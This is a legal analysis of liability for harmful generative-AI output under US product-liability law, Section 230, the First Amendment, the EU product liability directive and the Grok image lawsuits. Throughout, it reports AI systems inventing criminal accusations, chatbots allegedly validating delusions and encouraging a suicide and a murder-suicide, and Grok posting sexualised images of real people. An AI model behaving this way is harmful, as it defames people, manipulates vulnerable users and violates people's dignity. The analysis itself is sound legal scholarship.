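A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a car that leaves the factory without a bolt. Liability for these defects is strict, so excellent quality control is no defence. If a chatbot falsely accuses a lawyer of theft, a court would probably treat the answer as a design problem rather than one bad item in a good batch. The model produced likely words, as its provider designed it to, and it worked the same way when it answered the previous user correctly. A manufacturing defect would be something like a server on which the nudity filter failed to load. The councillor whom an image app depicted nude could win on that basis without proving carelessness, if the fault appeared in the logs.

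A design defect affects the whole product line, and American courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The councillor has a strong argument, since nobody who asks for a picture of a library opening expects a nude. The lawyer's argument is weaker, because providers warn that chatbots make mistakes and most users have probably seen a mistake. Oddly, a worse reputation for accuracy makes a chatbot harder to call defective under this test. The test also depends on what users expect, though the person harmed is somebody else.

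The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The claimant usually has to identify a safer design that was feasible at the time. The lawyer could propose a chatbot that checks any accusation of a crime against a source before showing it. She could also use Kalai and colleagues' work to propose a model whose developers had rewarded it for admitting ignorance. The councillor could propose a second program that checks each finished picture and blocks nudes of real people. The safer design must still be useful, so proposing a chatbot that refuses to discuss anyone at all would do little to support a claim.

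California accepts both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test, but reserves the first for products that ordinary people can judge from experience. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is a considerable advantage for a claimant who has never seen the provider's test results.

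The third kind of defect is a failure to warn of a danger. Claims based on it help users much more than other victims. A warning that answers may be false protects the lawyer only if readers heed it, and a warning that pictures may contain nudity would not have helped the councillor, because the app posted her picture before anyone looked at it. A provider can also cite the warning it already gives as a defence. In most American states, though, a warning does not excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have avoided with a different design.

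### How strict the liability really is

Despite its name, strict liability for defective design often works much like negligence, because the risk-utility test is close to the cost-benefit test that courts use to judge carelessness. The lack of a worthwhile filter makes a chatbot defective for the same reason it makes the provider negligent. Once the provider installs the filter, anyone the chatbot still harms will probably lose under either theory. Failure-to-warn claims also usually depend on whether the provider acted reasonably.

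Product liability still differs from negligence in some ways. Suppose two providers leave out the same feasible safeguard. One tested it for months and reasonably, but wrongly, concluded that it would not work. The other never considered it. A negligence jury might excuse the first provider, but the two products are equally unsafe, so a jury that looks only at the product should find against both. States disagree, however, about how far to judge a design by facts that nobody knew when the product went on sale. Product liability can also apply to a retailer that had no part in the design.

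Claimants tend to plead both strict liability and negligence because of this overlap. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists design defect and failure to warn under each.

### Whether an answer is a product

A court has to decide whether something is a product before it can consider whether it is defective. The leading case against claimants is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The federal appeals court in California held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not. It feared that people would hesitate to share ideas if they could be liable for them without fault. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts, so the negligence claim failed too.

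The *Winter* court had to explain why it had treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), it had upheld a finding that a chart for landing at Las Vegas was defective. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court went further and allowed strict liability for a chart that faithfully reproduced the government's faulty landing procedure. In *Winter*, the court compared charts to a compass, a technical tool that people use mechanically, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

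A chatbot resembles a chart in that it turns a mass of data into something people rely on without checking, and no author vouches for the result. It also resembles an encyclopedia, because it covers every subject and communicates in sentences. The lawyer's best argument is that she, too, is complaining about a tool that misreported data. A court would probably accept this more readily if the tool had a narrow purpose, such as checking job applicants' backgrounds, than if a general chatbot had accused her in the middle of a conversation.

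An image generator raises a similar problem. Courts have generally refused to treat pictures as products, but the councillor can argue that her complaint is about an editing tool that makes changes nobody requested.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on generative AI so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character A.I. is an app for chatting with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, downloaded it in April 2023 and mostly chatted with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. In February 2024 he took his own life moments after a character asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services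 and later licensed the company's model.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and she took Garcia's allegations as true for that purpose. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and Conway answered by splitting the claim. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Others concerned how the company had built the app:

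- it did not confirm users' ages;
- it gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content;
- its characters imitated human habits, down to the dots that appear while someone is typing.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the company's app distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

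Conway recognised that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This is the weakest step in her reasoning. Every harmful output is possible only because of some design choice, so a broad reading would eliminate the exception for ideas. A narrower reading would cover only defects that the company could fix without considering what the characters say, such as a missing age check. It would not cover the lawyer's complaint, because the missing source check matters only if the answer is false. *Garcia* is therefore more useful to users who say that a chatbot manipulated them than to people a chatbot describes.

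The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the case because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway let them assert their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She left open whether the output was protected, and the defendants could have raised the point again with evidence. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory", and the think tank AEI argues in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she was wrong.

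The negligence and failure-to-warn claims also survived. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk, which they could control. For the warning claim, Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger was enough. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires intentional or reckless conduct. She found that the alleged conduct did not meet the legal standard for outrageousness and was not directed at Garcia.

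Google also had to stay in the case, though it argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of an earlier model that the app was based on. Conway found that one could infer from this allegation that Google knew the product was defective. Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems.

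In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to a case summary in the National Law Review. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the distinction between design and content. Other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling, but lawyers cite it often. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as an extension of the social media addiction cases, in which some courts had already examined a platform's functions separately from its users' posts.

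### The cases that followed

The largest group of later cases is in San Francisco. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), in February 2026 the court there ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated under one judge. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is named after the legal theory the suits share, but the name is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

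A federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The suit blames a design that flatters and validates users. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of similar state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that Judge Richard Seeborg had refused because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim. That ruling did not require him to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

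In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even when claimants try to focus on the product, the parties soon end up arguing about what the company could foresee.

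No ruling since *Garcia* appears to have settled whether a chatbot's output can be a defective product. Restrepo and colleagues also found no settled doctrine for AI tools that invent legal precedents. They see a sign that such claims may become viable in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, where a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims over an algorithm's design go forward. Nearly all the chatbot cases involve death or serious psychological injury, so they offer little guidance on harm to reputation. The women suing xAI over Grok's sexualised images also rely on product liability, and their claims may give courts a better opportunity to consider harm to people who never used the system.

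### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds an exempt model into a commercial image app is liable for the model's defects.

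The rules apply to products that companies first market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The cutoff matters less for AI than for products that stay the same after sale, because a substantial modification, whether through an update or continued learning, counts as a new product from that moment. A major new model would probably qualify, but a small patch would not.

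A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the official explanations that accompany the articles fit unintended output well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer should help a provider less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. But the arrival of a better product does not by itself prove that the older one was defective, so a claimant cannot win merely by showing that a rival chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

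The European Union kept the burden of proof on the victim but made it lighter. Suppose the councillor becomes ill after the app posts the nude. She would proceed roughly as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the picture, the prompt and a medical report. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
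2. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The standard example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A nude in answer to a request for a library opening is a reasonable candidate.
3. If the app was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation.
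4. If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.

The provider can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak in a claim over accusations the system invented, since researchers have known for years that language models make things up.

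The Directive still distinguishes products from information. It treats an AI system as a product but excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already made that distinction in *Krone* (2021), a European counterpart to *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

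A provider could argue that a false answer is information in the same sense. The victim would reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas here the software itself produced the mistake. The victim's argument seems stronger, because the rules expressly cover AI systems and hold manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour, which would make little sense if they excluded everything a language model wrote.

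### What kinds of harm count in Europe

For most victims of false accusations and fake nudes, the bigger obstacle is that only three kinds of harm qualify: death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own. Reputational harm is not listed, so it does not qualify either.

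| What happens | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| The lawyer loses clients who believe the accusation | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The councillor is humiliated but does not become ill | No |
| The councillor develops a certified depressive illness that could need therapy | Yes, for treatment and for income she loses through the illness |
| A solar contractor loses orders over a false answer | No, only human beings can claim |
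| An AI agent destroys someone's private photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| An AI agent destroys files that a freelancer uses for work | No |

Once the councillor proves a certified illness, national law may also let her recover for pain and suffering. The lawyer's position is harder. Even if she becomes ill, she can recover income lost through the illness but not fees from clients who left because they thought she was a thief. She would have to claim those fees under defamation or personality-rights law, which the Directive does not change. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit in finance. JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the new rules would not change that because they do not cover purely financial losses.

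Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In December 2025, Germany's government approved a bill to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can, and the state may have to compensate people who lose out. The Directive also forbids states to give victims more protection than it does, so none can add reputational harm to the harms covered by this regime. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers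 were divided over bringing it back.

### The AI LEAD Act

The United States could also settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify them as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue, and states could keep stronger protections.

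The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027. If it became law, companies could no longer argue that a chatbot is merely a service. The bill covers mental anguish as well as physical injury, so it might help the councillor more than the new European rules. But *Gertz* would still require the lawyer to prove fault if the accusation concerned a public matter.

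### A way around libel law

Critics of the product liability approach object that it would let claimants avoid the fault rules of libel law. Mark Walters lost his libel suit against OpenAI partly because he could not show that anyone there was at fault for a false answer. If he could call the same answer a defective product and win without proving fault, *Sullivan* and *Gertz* would give AI companies little protection.

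In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a crude parody. The jury rejected his libel claim but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by choosing a different claim. If an AI answer counts as speech, the same reasoning would apply to a product liability claim over a false answer.

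Claimants can reply that a product claim targets the system rather than its output. This is persuasive for an app that lacks an age check, but much less so for the lawyer, whose injury depends entirely on the answer's content and on people believing it. Strict liability could also lead her provider to suppress true information, as the Court feared in *Sullivan*.

A better reply is that design-defect law is not very strict in practice. If the lawyer is a private person and proves that the provider left out a feasible and worthwhile source check, she has probably shown negligence, which is all *Gertz* requires for her to recover her actual losses. But she gains very little, because Volokh's design theory already lets her make that argument in a libel case. She might even be worse off, since American product law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and courts may refuse to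 extend it to lost reputation. The consumer-expectation test would let her avoid proving fault, so it is the version a court would be most likely to find unconstitutional.

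## Immunity and free-speech defences in the United States

In the United States, a victim who can prove every element of a libel, negligence or product claim may still lose, because providers have two more defences. Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, and the First Amendment limits how far the law can restrict or punish speech. The two are awkward to combine, because a provider using Section 230 has to argue that the words came from somebody else, while its own free-speech claim depends on the words being its own.

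### What Section 230 requires

Section 230 protects the "provider or user of an interactive computer service", and an online chatbot almost certainly counts as such a service. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) note that a model running entirely on a user's own device might not, because the definition refers to access to a computer server. A developer could probably bring such a model within the definition by having it check the time online.

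Section 230 forbids courts to treat such a service as the "publisher or speaker" of certain information. A libel claim requires that treatment, but some product claims do not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their complaint concerned the filter, not anything a user had posted. A claim that a chatbot app failed to check ages might avoid Section 230 in the same way. The lawyer whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft cannot avoid it this way, because her complaint is about what the answer said.

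The protection covers only information "provided by another information content provider", and most of the argument about AI concerns the word "another". An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same words, and a company that shares the responsibility loses the protection.

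Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, considers whether the chatbot itself could be the other party and quotes Volokh's warning that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with no recourse against anyone. A court is unlikely to treat the chatbot as the other party because software is not a legal person.

Courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, because in a loose sense every website helps to "develop" what appears on it. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect those questions or the resulting profiles, because the site had required the allegedly discriminatory content. The law did protect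 the site for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. In an example that suits AI well, the court said that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork loses it.

### From quotation to invention

The same test gives different answers for different kinds of output:

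| What the system does | Source of the harmful part | Is the provider protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a website's accusation word for word | The website | Almost certainly |
| Quotes accurate words in a misleading context | Disputed | Unclear |
| Summarises a source wrongly | The system | Probably not |
| Invents an accusation | The system | Almost certainly not |
| Adds nudity to a photo that the user only wanted to enlarge | The system | Almost certainly not |
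| Undresses someone because the user asked | The user and the system | Probably not |

The best precedent for providers is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found an extract that placed it right after the words "indecency with a child". He had never been involved in such a case. The extract came from a list of Texas court decisions in which his lawsuit happened to follow one about child abuse. He sued for $19.2 trillion and lost, because a federal appeals court held that Google had only reproduced somebody else's text.

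Henderson and colleagues nevertheless think that Section 230 would not protect a misleading context that an AI system adds to a quotation. They describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Although every word came from the website, the system's selection made the answer dangerous, which is very close to deleting the word "not". O'Kroley's extract is harder to distinguish from this example than they suggest, though it came with a link and had gaps that showed it was a fragment.

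Jeffery Battle has a somewhat stronger argument against immunity in his complaint about Bing. Bing joined his biography to that of a convicted man with the word "However", which implied that both described one person, though neither source said so. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), another federal appeals court denied immunity to a background-check company that had allegedly made court records misleading by summarising them in its own words. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, considers this a useful comparison for AI answers. The solar contractor Wolf River has an even stronger argument against immunity if it is right that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general.

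When a tool alters a photograph, the provider's claim to immunity depends on what the user supplied. Elizabeth Laraki's picture was innocent when the conference's manager uploaded it, and the tool added the open blouse. When a man asks a tool to undress his colleague, the unlawful purpose is his, and the provider can argue that it only offered a tool. But its system still drew the body, and under the statute partial responsibility for the content is enough to defeat immunity. A social network that hosts the finished picture after he posts it has a much stronger claim to protection, at least if its own tool did not make the picture.

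How a company trains its model may also matter. Henderson and colleagues observe that a company that pays contractors to write model answers looks more like an author than one that relies on its users' ratings. A legal rule based on this difference would reward relying on ratings, which is less safe because users can corrupt a model. In 2016, for example, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

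### Who thinks the statute covers AI

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later, but his reading matches the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view that year during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today" and that such content goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's material. His remark is weak evidence of how the Supreme Court would rule, though people often cite it as a sign. He made it in a question that asked the lawyer to assume the point, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

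Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, makes the fullest textual argument against immunity. A chatbot's provider is being sued over information that its own program composed, not information from another provider. Volokh argues that this holds even though the model learned its word patterns from other people's writing, because human authors also arrange words they have met elsewhere. Section 230 separately protects good-faith moderation, but Daily Journal points out that this protection is written for platforms moderating someone else's content.

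Jess Miers, a law professor, argued in March 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because output assembled from users' prompts and third-party data is still other people's information. Miers has since told Brown that providers are at least partial creators of what their systems generate and need a new immunity designed for AI. Miers would still excuse a company if a user deliberately got around its reasonable safeguards.

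Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers who write about advertising, defend immunity on a different ground. They say that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose, and that the content depends on what the user types. This argument is reasonable when a fraudster asks for a fraudulent advertisement, but much weaker when nobody intended any harm. If a user asks a neutral question about a lawyer and the tool answers with an accusation, the user has supplied nothing unlawful, so the provider cannot attribute the accusation to another wrongdoer.

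### Bouck and Suddeth

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California decided two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta won one case and initially lost the other. In both, scammers had promoted Chinese penny stocks so that they could sell their own shares at a high price.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the opinion in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Scam victims alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, one of which uses generative AI to write text and alter images. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, who appeared to be offering stock tips. The opinion also describes a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10 per cent a week.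 The tool produced the advertisement and added new lines, including a promise of steady income from "our proven system".

Meta argued that its tools were neutral. Seeborg answered that the extra wording "is still the creation of Meta", even if the scammers inspired it. If the allegations were true, Meta had helped to write the fraud, and Section 230 would not protect the company.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, the claimants argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam to more people. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had decided to fake the endorsements, and an algorithm that spreads whatever it receives does not change what an advertisement says. The same court had held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts. The rulings therefore distinguish handling other people's content from adding to it,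 and using AI does not by itself determine which a company has done. Other courts may apply Section 230 differently. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to protect TikTok's recommendations of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a child.

*Bouck* also bears on fault. The victims had to prove that Meta knew about the fraud, and Meta replied that software had done most of the reviewing. Seeborg called this response "confounding". In his view, the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer actual knowledge from the fact that they had passed review, and Meta could not plead ignorance on the ground that it had delegated the review to software. This goes well beyond the libel cases, where a claimant must show that a responsible person had the knowledge. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*,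 objects that the ruling turns a general awareness of fraud into specific knowledge and penalises a company for screening at all. That criticism seems right, because a program may pass an advertisement without detecting anything, and it is possible that no employee saw it.

Baran and colleagues worry about Seeborg's use of the word "creation", since he could have said only that Meta contributed materially. Someone who only assists a wrong usually has to know about it to be liable, but a company that makes a false advertisement itself can be directly liable under some laws without any intent.

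According to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Seeborg soon dismissed *Bouck* anyway, on 11 June, under a 1998 federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The statute applied because the victims had argued that Meta helped write the false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason on 17 July. There appears to have been no appeal in *Bouck*, so the ruling on Section 230 remains one trial judge's view of unproven allegations.

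### No ruling yet on a chatbot's own words

By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own statements. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the treatment of generative output as a question courts have yet to face. Defendants have given courts few chances to decide it. Google did not invoke the statute when it tried to have Robby Starbuck's case dismissed, and Fortune (2025) quotes an observer who thought Character.AI's failure to raise it showed that the company considered it a poor defence. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identifies a suit by three Tennessee teenagers as a possible test.

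An appeal court may not answer this question for years. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Techdirt reports that the court treated the statute as a defence against liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can appeal. A weak Section 230 argument is now less useful to an AI provider in the western states, since a provider that loses it early usually has to hand over internal records. A victim can still appeal at once if a judge dismisses the whole case, so the first appellate ruling could well come in a victim's appeal.

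### Whether unintended output is speech

If Section 230 does not apply, the provider can raise a First Amendment defence. The lack of intent may help the victim, because some scholars argue that words nobody meant to say are not speech. Whether the First Amendment protects the output depends partly on whose right is at stake.

The provider could claim the output as its own speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company chooses the training data and the human feedback, and these choices shape the answers much as hiring and house rules shape a newspaper. They admit that the comparison is difficult to apply to output that nobody at the company could have predicted. Salib (2024) argues that the makers of general-purpose models are not trying to convey a message of their own, because they want a system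 that can say nearly anything.

Four Supreme Court justices have shown some sympathy for such doubts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar question in an opinion that two others joined. A provider's claim to be speaking is particularly weak when the output is a false accusation that the provider would disown.

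Volokh, Lemley and Henderson therefore rely mainly on the user's right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, whether or not a foreign government had any. Volokh and colleagues add that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he died over two thousand years ago. They also argue that users need AI to prepare their own speech, just as a witness needs a camera to publish a video of the police.

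Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that there must be speech before anyone can have a right to hear it, and that speech requires a human being who intends to communicate. They compare virtually everything a general-purpose model produces to scraps of black cloth on a factory floor, which the First Amendment does not protect, even though it protected students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War. They accept that a developer who directs a model towards a particular message might be speaking through it. They also point out that Google tells users of Gemini in its office software not to attribute the suggestions to Google. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that a sound does not become speech because somebody hears it, and gives the example of a falling tree.

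The critics are right that the older cases do not settle the matter, because both Aristotle and the foreign propagandists meant what they wrote. But the critics' rule would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise the governor or discuss abortion, and users could not object. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, avoids this problem by looking at the restriction instead of the machine. He argues that AI has no rights, but that a law limiting it may violate the rights of human readers, and that a ban on one viewpoint is more suspect than a rule that ignores content. This approach is more convincing because the danger of government censorship does not depend on what happens inside a model.

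### How free speech would limit liability

First Amendment protection would not make providers immune. Volokh stresses that the existing exception for defamation applies to AI output too. But protection would preserve libel law's fault rules. If output is not speech, those rules have no obvious basis, and a state could make the provider pay for every false accusation.

Users have little interest in reading a false accusation. The free-speech argument based on listeners' interests is strongest for true information that a provider might suppress if it had to pay damages for every error.

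Victims could also weaken their own claims by pressing the critics' argument too far. If a chatbot's words mean no more than patterns in the clouds, as the law professor Dan Burk's comparison suggests, a provider could say that they cannot accuse anyone of anything. Volokh's answer is that libel depends on how a reasonable reader understands the words. Companies that advertise their models' scores on the bar exam want readers to take the answers seriously. A court could accept that answer and still hold that nobody was speaking, because how readers understand the words does not determine whether anyone was speaking.

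Volokh suggests that non-consensual deepfake pornography is "perhaps" among the kinds of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. If it is protected, a ban such as Minnesota's would have to survive strict scrutiny, as xAI argues.

Some lawyers think that if output falls outside Section 230 because it is the company's own, it should at least receive First Amendment protection. The appeal court in *Anderson* reasoned in the other direction, finding that TikTok lost immunity because its choices were expressive. In a follow-up note, Crowell & Moring warn that an order by Judge Edward Davila on 5 August 2026 casts doubt on whether courts will accept the lawyers' view. A provider could lose both defences if a judge found that its system created an accusation but that nobody was expressing anything.

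### Bills in Congress

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded claims involving generative AI from Section 230 immunity. Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has continued to call for repealing Section 230 altogether.

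Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility varies with the prompt and the safeguards, and because smaller companies might withdraw useful tools. The bill would probably have changed little for accusations invented by an AI, which are already unprotected under most readings of the statute. It would have mattered more in intermediate cases, such as when an AI tool polishes a user's libellous post without adding to the libel.

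Other proposals would protect AI companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one of them, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, from a budget bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish specified information about them. It would not affect claims by third parties defamed by a consumer chatbot. Congress does not appear to have enacted any exclusion, immunity or general pre-emption of state AI liability law by early December 2026.

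A future pre-emption law that overrode only state rules written for AI could remove Minnesota's nudification ban and perhaps California's AB 316. Libel and negligence law apply to everyone, so the lawyer would keep her claim unless Congress also barred state-law liability for AI output.

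## Lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images

In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok posted sexualised pictures of real people on X, the social network that xAI's group owns. Victims have sued, as have a British member of parliament and three American states. Their lawsuits together use most of the legal routes available against a provider. xAI has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

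### What happened in December and January

The fullest account is the plaintiff's complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (Rios, Drake and Hannaway, 2026). Paying users of X could already tag @grok in a post and ask it to make or edit an image. On 24 December 2025 xAI gave the feature to everyone. Anyone could then ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. Users asked it to put women in bikinis, then in transparent bikinis or ones made of dental floss, and in sexual poses.

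The New York Times put the number of sexualised images at 1.8 million, or 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that is suing xAI. The center took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, sorted them with AI software and scaled up the results. About 65 per cent of the sample counted as sexualised, so the total is fairly reliable if the software sorted correctly. The figure for children corresponds to only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

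The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes pictures that users made from text alone, and many that the Take It Down Act would not cover. This makes the total a poor measure of how many people have a legal claim, although it is a good measure of how much sexual material Grok posted.

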